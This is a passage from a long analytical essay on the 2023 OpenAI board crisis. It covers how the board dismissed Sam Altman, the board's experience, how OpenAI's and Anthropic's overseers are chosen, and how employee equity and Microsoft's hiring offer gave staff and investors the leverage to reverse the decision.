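As an emergency measure, though, a merger had almost no chance. The directors would have had to settle Microsoft's rights, the investors' stakes and the future of several hundred employees, without a chief executive those employees would follow. Amodei had left OpenAI after disagreements about how to run it, and Toner had just published an article praising Anthropic, his company. Anyone who already suspected that the directors cared more about Anthropic's approach than about OpenAI was bound to see the talks as proof. If the directors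 saw a merger as a serious possibility, they should have explored it months earlier.

### Could destroying OpenAI serve its mission?

Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission is the clearest case of a defensible position badly explained. According to Sutskever, she was answering executives who had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

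This is a reasonable statement about a nonprofit. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its survival was a means to that end. A charity's directors may wind it up if that is the best way to serve its purpose. OpenAI had also declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and its investors had agreed to put the Charter first. This would matter if, for example, a company were about to release a system that its directors had good reason to think catastrophic.

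Foley & Lardner's lawyers, however, have doubts about whether the law lets directors put the interests of "all of humanity" ahead of those of the company's investors and employees. They note that Delaware courts judge the directors of nonprofits by standards developed for ordinary companies. But those standards mainly concern how carefully and loyally directors pursue an organisation's purpose, and OpenAI's purpose was not profit. Fried and Reiter's view that nothing obliged the directors to protect investors at the mission's expense seems the better reading for 2023, though no court ruled on the question.

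The remark failed with employees because it did not explain what they wanted to know, which was why *this* dismissal was worth the risk to their company. Lightcap had just told them that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, and the directors had offered no other grave reason. Together, Lightcap's message and the remark seemed to mean that the directors would let OpenAI collapse over a breakdown in communications. The employees quoted the remark against the directors in their letter.

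Toner told the Wall Street Journal a few weeks later that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She could have told the executives this on the weekend of the dismissal without conceding any principle, but she would also have needed a plan for keeping the company together.

### What would a better-prepared dismissal look like?

Foley & Lardner advise boards to think several moves ahead, as in chess, about how employees, investors and others will react, and then about how people will respond to those reactions. They recommend bringing in lawyers, bankers and communications specialists. An experienced director may have been through a few dozen crises or major deals in a career, while advisers handle dozens every year. Delaware courts also look favourably on directors who consult competent, independent advisers. Applied to OpenAI, that advice suggests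 roughly this order:

1. **Hire lawyers who answer only to the independent directors.** Lawyers who normally work for the chief executive have divided loyalties, and employees may not trust them with complaints.
2. **Investigate and keep a record.** The lawyers interview people with first-hand knowledge and write down what they can prove. The directors then decide whether it justifies dismissal or something milder.
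3. **Secure a successor.** The person sees the evidence and agrees in advance to defend the decision. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body for board members, encourages boards to plan for an emergency succession as a matter of routine, so a conversation about who could step in need not reveal that a dismissal is coming.
4. **Prepare the explanations.** Employees, investors and the public need different amounts of detail, but the accounts must agree. The directors should approve anything that managers send to staff about the reasons, which would have prevented the confusion over Lightcap's memo.
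5. **Choose the day and make the calls.** The largest investors hear shortly before the announcement, and the directors meet the staff straight after it.

The governance experts interviewed by MacLellan gave a good deal of weight to the last step, the timing of the announcement. Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University said that announcing the dismissal on a Friday afternoon deprived employees of conversations that might have reassured them and "just looks fishy". Foley & Lardner add that no other news competed with the announcement on a quiet Friday before a holiday week. The directors also acted while employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so the staff had a direct reason to want Altman back.

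The serious weakness of this procedure is that every interview, job offer and courtesy call gives somebody a chance to warn the chief executive. Altman reversed his dismissal in less than five days. With a week's notice he could probably have prevented it, since changing one vote would have been enough. Telling Microsoft early would have been especially dangerous. Nadella sided with Altman as soon as he could, and if the board had called him on Thursday, he might have demanded a delay and then called Altman. Giving Microsoft an hour's notice on Friday would have been courteous and much less risky, but it would not have won the company's support.

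A fair hearing is the hardest step to fit in, because the directors cannot hear Altman's side without telling him what they suspect. They could put him on paid leave first and hear him afterwards. They would still need four votes and a stand-in whom the staff respected. But they would be defending an unfinished inquiry instead of a final verdict, and they could bring him back without having to resign themselves. The drawback is that for several weeks nobody would know who will run the company. At OpenAI, many researchers might have left in that time, because rivals were eager to hire them.

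Even a full explanation might not have saved the dismissal. Murati told Altman that by Sunday night the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, yet she kept working for his return. She already knew many of those reasons, so other employees might have reacted differently. But her case suggests that some of them would have accepted much of the criticism and still wanted Altman back.

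A proper inquiry might have led the directors to keep Altman, perhaps with a formal warning and stricter rules on what he had to tell the board. WilmerHale did not think his conduct required removal, though the directors could reasonably have disagreed. If their own lawyers had told them the same thing in October and they had settled for the warning, Toner and McCauley would probably have kept their seats and the power to dismiss Altman if he misled them again.

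## Would more experienced or better-known directors have prevailed?

Sutskever blamed the rushed dismissal on the board's inexperience. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the directors had been inexperienced in, he answered, "In board matters." This was a narrow claim about procedure, and he did not say that more experienced directors would have kept Altman out. His criticism also applied to himself, since he was one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal.

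*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, from the business school INSEAD, says the board had limited experience and diversity, and too few "corporate heavyweights" to understand Microsoft and manage the relationship with it. GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for company directors, asks in *The OpenAI saga* whether the members knew enough about finance and corporate governance. The Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* cites an unnamed investor who thought the board had little traditional governance left after Reid Hoffman's departure. At the trial in May 2026, Nadella said it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News.

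These opinions deserve only limited weight. GUBERNA's article wrongly states that D'Angelo left the board. Nadella had pressed for Altman's return, and Musk was suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

### Four qualities that the debate mixes

"Experienced" can mean that a director has run boards before, has a public reputation, understands AI, or can stand up to the chief executive. Each of these qualities would have affected the outcome differently, and a director with one of them may be less likely to have another.

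Board experience would mostly have improved the procedure. A director who had been through a contested dismissal would probably have insisted on a proper inquiry and on a successor who agreed with the decision. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, told Fortune (2023) that the replacement board needed more people with governance experience, as well as legal and cybersecurity knowledge. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a better-structured board might have sounded the alarm earlier, "possibly by resigning". Resigning would have been a strange way to protect the mission, though, because it would have left Altman with fewer critics on the board. Lack of board experience is also the easiest of the four gaps to fill, because directors can hire advisers.

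A director's reputation influences people outside the boardroom. The Corporate Governance Institute, a training company, notes that Nadella admitted he did not know most of the directors. An old acquaintance on the board could have called him on the Friday and asked him to wait. But Nadella would have asked why they had dismissed Altman. He testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, and a famous director with no better answer would have gained the board a day or two at most.

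Reputation among the staff might have mattered more, but Sutskever already had it. He was a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and few people in the field had a higher standing with researchers, yet his vote did not win the employees over. Unlike the other three directors, he had worked alongside them for eight years, but he still badly misjudged their reaction. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

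Technical knowledge made little difference that week. GUBERNA thinks the old board may have had enough of it. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, worried more about the new board. He told Fortune that Taylor and Summers would bring "a sense of order" but that the board also needed people who understood where AI was going. In the dispute over Altman, the directors had to establish facts, such as who had said what about a safety review, and Sutskever could not tell from his expertise whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that review. A director's grasp of AI would matter far more if the board had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

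Independence from Altman made the vote possible. It is also the quality that experience and reputation are most likely to weaken, because people who have spent decades running technology companies tend to know one another, invest together and owe one another favours.

### What the 2023 board suggests

D'Angelo's case comes closest to testing whether more experienced directors would have prevailed. Besides running Quora, he had been chief technology officer of Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, a listed software company. Even with his experience, the board did not conduct an inquiry, secure a committed successor or give a usable public explanation.

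Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who removed Altman to keep his seat. Perhaps Altman's side found a fellow technology executive easier to accept, or perhaps the settlement needed somebody from the old board. Either way, his standing seems to have done more to keep him on the board than to make the decision hold. But he was only one director, and three like him might have behaved differently.

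INSEAD Knowledge treats the three vacancies as a weakness, since the board "seemed unable to replace" the members it had lost. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, explains that a majority of directors could add or remove members. The board had three executives and three independents, so neither group could fill a seat without help from the other. But on Sutskever's account, the same departures made the dismissal feasible.

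If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, the four would have needed a fifth vote. Hoffman seems the least likely to have provided it, since Semafor suggested that he might have prevented the dismissal. Zilis is harder to predict because she later complained about how little the board heard from management. Nobody has said how Hurd would have voted. A fuller board might have dismissed Altman by a more convincing margin, but it is at least as likely that somebody would have talked the others out of it or told Altman.

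Once Sutskever had joined the three independent directors, they had enough votes to appoint new directors as well as to remove Altman. As a middle course, they could have shown the evidence to a retired judge or a former cabinet secretary and announced that person's appointment together with Altman's dismissal. The new director would have given the decision some of the stature it lacked, and would have had time to point out the weaknesses in Sutskever's memo. Although every approach to a candidate would have risked a leak, and a careful candidate might have refused to join a board that was about to start a fight, the directors had more than a month to find someone.

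INSEAD Knowledge also defends the directors, arguing that the founders had set the board up to fail. It says the outside directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and then found themselves responsible for a business inside one, with founders who were falling out. That does not fit Toner, who joined in 2021, two years after OpenAI created the capped-profit subsidiary. The article is more persuasive when it says that no six people could have the range of competence needed to decide how fast AI should develop for the benefit of humanity. But in November 2023 the directors were deciding whether they could trust their chief executive, a much more ordinary question that boards everywhere have to answer.

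A more eminent board would most likely never have fired Altman. People who think a warning and tighter reporting would have been enough can count that as a success, while those who think he had to go would still consider it a failure, though a more comfortable one for the directors.

### Did effective altruism give the directors a blind spot?

Some critics blamed the directors' beliefs rather than their inexperience. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that week that effective altruism was the board members' religion and that its misapplication could have set back progress in AI. The movement's reputation was already damaged because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed a year earlier.

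A more careful version of the criticism is that Toner and McCauley came from the movement's small circle of linked charities and research groups, so they may have shared assumptions that neither thought to question. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission is a plausible example. The remark is close to a truism among people who study catastrophic risks for a living, but it sounded like a threat to an employee waiting to sell shares.

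Some evidence also supports the complaint about legitimacy. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined the board. Loeber found that Toner replaced Karnofsky on OpenAI's list of directors in the autumn of 2021, and infers that Karnofsky picked her. If that is right, the seat passed between two people in the same network, and the staff, who had no say in the choice, had little reason to feel that Toner spoke for them.

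The theory explains the vote poorly, though. Half of the votes came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom came out of the effective altruism movement. Much of the evidence came from Murati and concerned Altman's honesty, and a director could object to being misled whatever their view of AI risk. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of incompetence and did not mention effective altruism.

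Toner and McCauley have not accepted that they were the wrong people for the job. BGR quotes a 2024 essay in which they wrote that "we stand by the board's action", citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect the company's mission. A decent argument for their position is that OpenAI's promise to put the mission before its investors' money means little unless some of the directors believe in it. A board made up only of people who found the promise strange would have been more popular with the staff but unable to serve its main purpose.

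The theory better explains why the dismissal was so hard to defend. Directors with ties to one movement, some of whose members also had ties to Anthropic, would not look neutral while discussing a merger with Anthropic. A third safety-minded director from outside that movement, such as a nuclear regulator or an aviation investigator, would have made the same concerns harder to dismiss as the beliefs of one group.

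### Who holds these positions now?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since recruited much better-known people. At Anthropic, the comparable body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and elect a majority of the company's directors.

| Body | Company executives | AI safety, or charities close to effective altruism | Business, government and other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
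| OpenAI board, November 2023 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | Adam D'Angelo |
| OpenAI Foundation board, autumn 2026 | Sam Altman | Paul Christiano (AI safety researcher), Zico Kolter (computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon) | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann (formerly Gates Foundation), Paul Nakasone (retired general), Adebayo Ogunlesi (infrastructure investor), Nicole Seligman (formerly Sony Entertainment), David Vélez (Nubank), Robin Vince (BNY) |
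| Anthropic's trustees, September 2023 | None | Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), Zach Robinson (Effective Ventures US), Kanika Bahl (Evidence Action), Neil Buddy Shah (Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly GiveWell) | Jason Matheny (RAND) |
| Anthropic's trustees, October 2026 | None | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Richard Fontaine (Center for a New American Security), Ben Bernanke (formerly Federal Reserve), Christopher Stubbs (Harvard astrophysicist); one vacancy |

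The columns are rough. Shah and Bahl ran global health charities, a cause that effective altruists support, and neither was an AI specialist. Matheny had led research for the US intelligence agencies, but he had also founded the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. Anthropic's first trustees and OpenAI's safety-minded directors therefore came from much the same circles. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a machine-compiled reference page, describes a shift among the trustees, as of March 2026, from AI safety and effective altruism towards national security and global governance. The appointments of Bernanke and Stubbs have since taken the Trust further from its origins.

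Anthropic has gained people whom outsiders could not easily call amateurs. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through the 2008 financial crisis. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) calls him a "rare institutional heavyweight". If he said publicly that Anthropic's managers were misleading the trustees, investors would at least want to know why. Stubbs brings scientific judgement rather than fame. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praising his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

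The directors that the trustees elect are also mostly business leaders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, by inference, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. An unfilled seat can shift power at Anthropic, as it did at OpenAI. The trustees' fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, which left the board with three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

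Choosing directors for their experience or reputation can leave a board with less safety expertise. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, The Mendocino Voice reported. That was a fair description of Taylor and Summers, but it is less true of OpenAI now that Kolter and Christiano have joined. At Anthropic, none of the four trustees in place in October 2026 was an AI safety researcher, so they need others, usually Anthropic's own staff, to tell them when a model is dangerous.

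Christiano's career is a counterexample to the simple story that safety people gave way to the establishment. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and then became one of Anthropic's first trustees. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee.

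Christiano has criticized the AI industry much more harshly than Toner did. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that AI companies, "including OpenAI", were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). In 2023 Altman and Sutskever discussed removing Toner after she published a far milder article. By contrast, when the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

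The OpenAI Foundation presented OpenAI's other recent recruits, Vélez and Vince, as leaders who had taken global institutions through technological change. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Running a large bank is good preparation for a listing, but it may not prepare a director to overrule a chief executive, especially as both men are chief executives themselves.

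Independence is the hardest quality for outsiders to judge. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman", but outsiders can't tell whether a board is deferring to him or happens to agree with him. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that watchdog groups worry because most of the directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to hold to its mission. Some overseers have also moved into management. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 and became a senior OpenAI executive the next year. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that either did anything improper, but overseers who might want a job at the company have a reason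 to stay on good terms with its managers.

OpenAI replaced its directors in 2023 as a direct result of the crisis, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have given it as the reason for later appointments. The OpenAI Foundation tied Christiano's appointment to the restructuring of October 2025 and the reviews by two state attorneys general. Anthropic attributed the choice of Stubbs to his record as a scientist. Anthropic's Trust predates the crisis; its advisers called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), three weeks before Altman's dismissal. Two of the first trustees also left for reasons of their own, Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Even so, the people who chose their successors may well have had the crisis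 in mind.

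## Why could employees and investors reverse the decision?

In November 2023 nobody had the legal power to overrule OpenAI's directors, who controlled the company's name, its code and every senior job. But the several hundred people who knew how to build its models could resign at any time, and Microsoft owned the computers they used.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, calls this kind of power informal control. Investors who pay in instalments can refuse to pay the next one. A technology company can withhold computing power, and a star founder can threaten to leave. Weiss thinks anyone who wants to know who controls an AI company should look beyond its legal documents and ask who is most indispensable to its survival.

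### The share sale

Employees were waiting for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company can sell their shares at a set price. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees had had few earlier chances to sell. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, the company's previous valuation was $29 billion, so shares that employees had kept were now worth almost three times as much.

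As Siegler relays from The Information, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion if they included Sutskever. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees. Most held far less, because the average includes founders such as Brockman, whose stake was worth $30 billion by 2026, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Still, for many of the staff, their share was probably the largest sum they would ever be offered.

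Altman's dismissal put the employee share sale in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites press reports that investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering writing down their own stakes in OpenAI to zero. A write-down changes only the investor's accounts and takes no money from the company. But employees could see that nobody was going to buy their shares at the planned $86 billion valuation while OpenAI was in turmoil. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a reported valuation of $80 billion.

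### Microsoft's offer to the staff

People who threaten to resign are more convincing if they have somewhere to go. By Saturday 18 November, a day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Nadella testified that hiring Altman and his colleagues could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That matches Lightcap's figure and probably comes from it. Microsoft was therefore considering spending almost twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI.

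Nadella said he made the offer because employees were about to leave anyway and he did not want them "picked off by these recruiters" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". But Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

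Microsoft's shareholders seem to have liked the plan. The company's market value rose by $63 billion on the Monday, when it looked as if most of OpenAI would follow Altman to Microsoft (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*). Some of that rise only made up for Friday's fall after news of the dismissal, but it meant that Nadella could carry out the plan without upsetting shareholders.

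### Computing power and intellectual property

Microsoft had nearly everything else it needed to carry on OpenAI's work. It had built custom supercomputers for OpenAI and had an exclusive licence to sell products based on its technology, although OpenAI could also sell its own. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how the technology reached the market. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, but this limit did little to help the directors in 2023, because nobody had built AGI.

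According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman had once told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting it off from its servers. Doing so would have hurt Microsoft too, and on the Friday each company could badly damage the other. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

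Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff upset this balance. Microsoft already had the computers and the licence, so if the researchers had joined, it would hardly have needed OpenAI any more. OpenAI would have kept its name, code and Charter, but it would have had few people left and would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

### The investors' campaign

The other investors had less leverage. They could withdraw from the tender offer, complain to the press and the directors, and refuse to put in more money. Weiss considers refusing more money one of investors' strongest tools, because a startup nearly out of cash must accept their terms or look for new backers, who will wonder why the old ones stopped investing. OpenAI was in a similar position with Microsoft. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised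 that January, much of it as computing credits.

OpenAI had capped its investors' profits partly so that they would press less for profit. Weiss doubts that caps have much effect on technology companies, which often invest to get early access to products or to sell more cloud computing. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. Microsoft's cap was also generous. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment.

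Nadella also had a say in who replaced the directors. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board later. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Taylor, the new chair, pointed out that the outgoing board had formally appointed its successors.

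Even if both statements are true, Microsoft could still have had a great deal of influence. The old directors signed the appointments, but by then they were negotiating the terms of their departure. Luciano-Adams quotes Nadella as saying he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

### One employee's choice

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an OpenAI engineer has shares worth $3 million if all the staff stay. Suppose also that the company loses value in proportion to the staff it loses, so if a quarter leave, the shares are worth a quarter less. A job at Microsoft, with a package that replaces some of the shares, is worth $1.5 million to the engineer.

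| Colleagues expected to leave | Value of staying | Value of moving to Microsoft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $1.5 million | Stay |
| 25% | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | Stay |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No difference |
| 75% | $0.75 million | $1.5 million | Leave |
| 95% | $0.15 million | $1.5 million | Leave |

If *p* is the share of colleagues who leave, staying is worth $3 million × (1 − *p*), and the tipping point is 50%. By this calculation, an engineer should do what they expect most colleagues to do, whatever they think of Altman. If everybody reasons this way, a shared expectation that most will stay, or that most will leave, comes true.

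Without Microsoft's offer, the engineer might have valued the best alternative at only $0.6 million, because finding a job takes time and a new employer would not replace the shares. The tipping point would then have been 80%. Microsoft's offer made leaving more attractive, so fewer departures were needed to start a rush. If Microsoft had replaced the shares in full, which it was at least considering, judging by the $25 billion estimate, the engineer would have had no financial reason to stay even if nobody else left.

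Signing the employees' letter was also much easier than leaving. Nobody who signed had to resign that day, and if the directors gave in, the engineer would keep the job and the $3 million. One signature among hundreds would hardly change the outcome, but an employee who didn't sign might find that awkward to explain to Altman later. Each new signature gave those still hesitating more reason to expect a mass departure.

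The example leaves out employees' families, visas and opinions, and an AI company's value would probably not fall in a straight line as people left. Losing one essential team might ruin the company, in which case the tipping point would come sooner. The example still explains how nearly all employees could sign even if many of them didn't want to work at Microsoft.

### Employees as "superstakeholders"

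The Harvard Law Review chapter builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to give up their social commitments under market pressure. They imagine a buyer who offers shareholders a good price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable and dirtier. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but a single small holding won't decide the sale, so each feels little responsibility and sells. OpenAI's employees faced a similar problem when they decided whether to sign the employee letter.

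Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, and so did OpenAI's structure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this was "solving for the wrong variable". OpenAI paid its employees partly in shares, and its main supplier, Microsoft, was also an investor. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, but they also supply something the company cannot do without. OpenAI's researchers could therefore stop the work if they were unhappy, while an ordinary shareholder can only sell.

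Employees usually have a reason to be cautious, because they lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails. According to the chapter, this hardly applied to OpenAI's researchers, who could find new jobs within days. Their shares also gave them a large part of the gains from growth.

This account is very convincing about the power of the staff and Microsoft, but less so about what the staff wanted, because it infers their motives mainly from how OpenAI paid them. The chapter, published a year before the trial, describes its account of the crisis as speculation. It also overstates the rise in the shares' value, giving it as nearly 300% when an increase from $29 billion to $80 billion is about 176%.

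### Why directors who cared about the mission gave way

Weiss explains why even perfectly public-spirited directors might give in to this kind of pressure. In Weiss's example, such directors control a startup that is about to release its first product. They could add a safety feature that would make the product 10 points more valuable to society but a little less profitable. The startup is nearly out of money, and its investor threatens to let it close, which would be worth 0 to society, unless it releases the product at once.

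| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | What free directors do | What directors under threat do | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Release nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

The directors never release a harmful product, but in the last row they give up the safety feature because a good product without it is still better than no product. The investor has the most power over directors who believe the company does some good. It would have no power over directors who were willing to let the company close no matter what was lost, but Weiss thinks they would also deprive society of useful products.

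OpenAI's directors faced a similar choice, though over a chief executive rather than a safety feature. They wanted OpenAI without Altman, but by Monday they could only bring him back or keep a nearly empty company while its researchers worked for Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever said he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary".

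Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission gave the directors little bargaining power. A board that is willing to close its company can refuse almost any demand if closing it would also end the dangerous work, but OpenAI's work would have continued at Microsoft.

The weak point of Weiss's example is the investor's threat. An investor who lets a startup close loses its own money, so directors might reasonably refuse to give in. OpenAI's directors could have refused too if Microsoft had only threatened to switch off the servers, since Microsoft's own products relied on OpenAI. The threat to hire OpenAI's staff was far more believable because Microsoft stood to gain from carrying it out.

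### How much of it was about money?

The case that money was the employees' main motive rests on timing and scale. They were about to sell shares at nearly three times the earlier valuation, and the dismissal endangered the sale. Within three days, almost all of them had demanded that the directors reverse the dismissal. The threat to the sale very likely influenced many of them.

Money does not explain why Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher, supported Altman's return, though. She testified that she did so only because she feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse into Microsoft. According to a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot, she said she had thought his return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". She was testifying for Musk and was critical of how OpenAI had treated safety, so she had no obvious reason to flatter the campaign for Altman. However, she was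 recalling her motives two and a half years later, and one researcher's account cannot establish the motives of 747 people.

In the letter, employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Once she believed her colleagues would go, bringing Altman back was the surest way to keep them at a company controlled by a nonprofit, so she had a reason to support a letter she might have been expected to oppose. An employee who cared only about safety could therefore want the same outcome as one who cared only about the share sale.

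Sutskever's vote is harder to explain by money alone. He voted to dismiss Altman even though, on Lightcap's figures, his own stake was worth about $4 billion. He may not have realised that he was putting it at risk, since he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal. But if money had been his main concern, he would surely have asked about the risk.

Employees were also under pressure. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. This account is second-hand, and a phone call from a popular founder is not necessarily intimidation. Even so, it would have been hard for a junior employee to tell Brockman that the directors might be right, particularly when the directors had not explained their reasons.

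The directors' silence also made loyalty to Altman easier. Employees wrote in their letter that the dismissal had "undermined our mission" (Fortune, 2023), so they were, at least in public, defending the same mission as the directors. Altman had hired many of the employees or worked with them for years, and most had probably never spoken to McCauley or Toner.

Looking at who signed can't separate money from the employees' other motives. If money had been decisive, people with few shares should have signed less often than people with many, but 97% signed, which leaves too few holdouts to compare. Most plausibly, the share sale made employees badly want the crisis to end quickly, and Altman's return was the only quick ending anyone had offered them.

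### Possible counterweights

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Companies already tie executives' pay to environmental targets in a similar way, but research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always meet those targets. Safety is also hard to measure, and the usual three-year period is too short for dangers that may take a decade to appear. Such shares would not have helped in November 2023 anyway, because they too would have been worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

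The chapter also discusses paying staff in cash, which the company could raise through unusual kinds of debt. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would be a low-interest loan that turned into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing the value of everyone else's stake. Few investors want to lend on such terms, and OpenAI could hardly have raised $25 billion this way. Employees without shares would also have less to lose by leaving, so a rival could hire them more easily.

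More frequent share sales are a more practical remedy. OpenAI has moved towards them since the crisis, mainly to satisfy current and former employees. If staff can sell some shares every few months, each sale matters less, and a board is less likely to dismiss a chief executive just before the largest payout in the company's history. The directors could also have waited for the tender offer to close. They would have kept a chief executive they did not trust for a few more months, but waiting would have removed the most obvious reason for the staff to panic.

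OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff in large numbers for at least a few months after a change of chief executive. This would have blocked Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which Toner thought so important. But California, where OpenAI is based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job, and American antitrust enforcers treat stand-alone promises between companies not to hire each other's staff as illegal. A short, narrow promise within a genuine partnership has a better chance of surviving in court.

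Such a clause would not bind anyone else, and Nadella's remark about recruiters suggests that others were ready to hire. But they would probably have hired people in small groups, making it harder for Altman's supporters to threaten to move the whole team together. Microsoft might have refused the clause or asked for something in return. Weiss notes that investors gained bargaining power as OpenAI's need for money grew, so the best time to ask was 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion.

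A company with more than one computing supplier can survive a quarrel with one of them. Since 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft have made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer all its products through any cloud company, GeekWire reported in May 2026. Anthropic has had both Google and Amazon as investors and suppliers. But a second supplier doesn't necessarily protect the company's directors. In 2023 it could have offered OpenAI's staff jobs, as Microsoft did, and might have tried to outbid Microsoft.

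OpenAI's directors could have built trust with staff earlier, with little effort, by meeting employees regularly without managers present. They could have explained, long before any crisis, what the nonprofit was for and when it might overrule the company. They needed only enough respected people to say publicly that they would wait a week for an explanation, even if some employees disagreed with the directors. Others facing the engineer's choice could then have expected the company to hold together.

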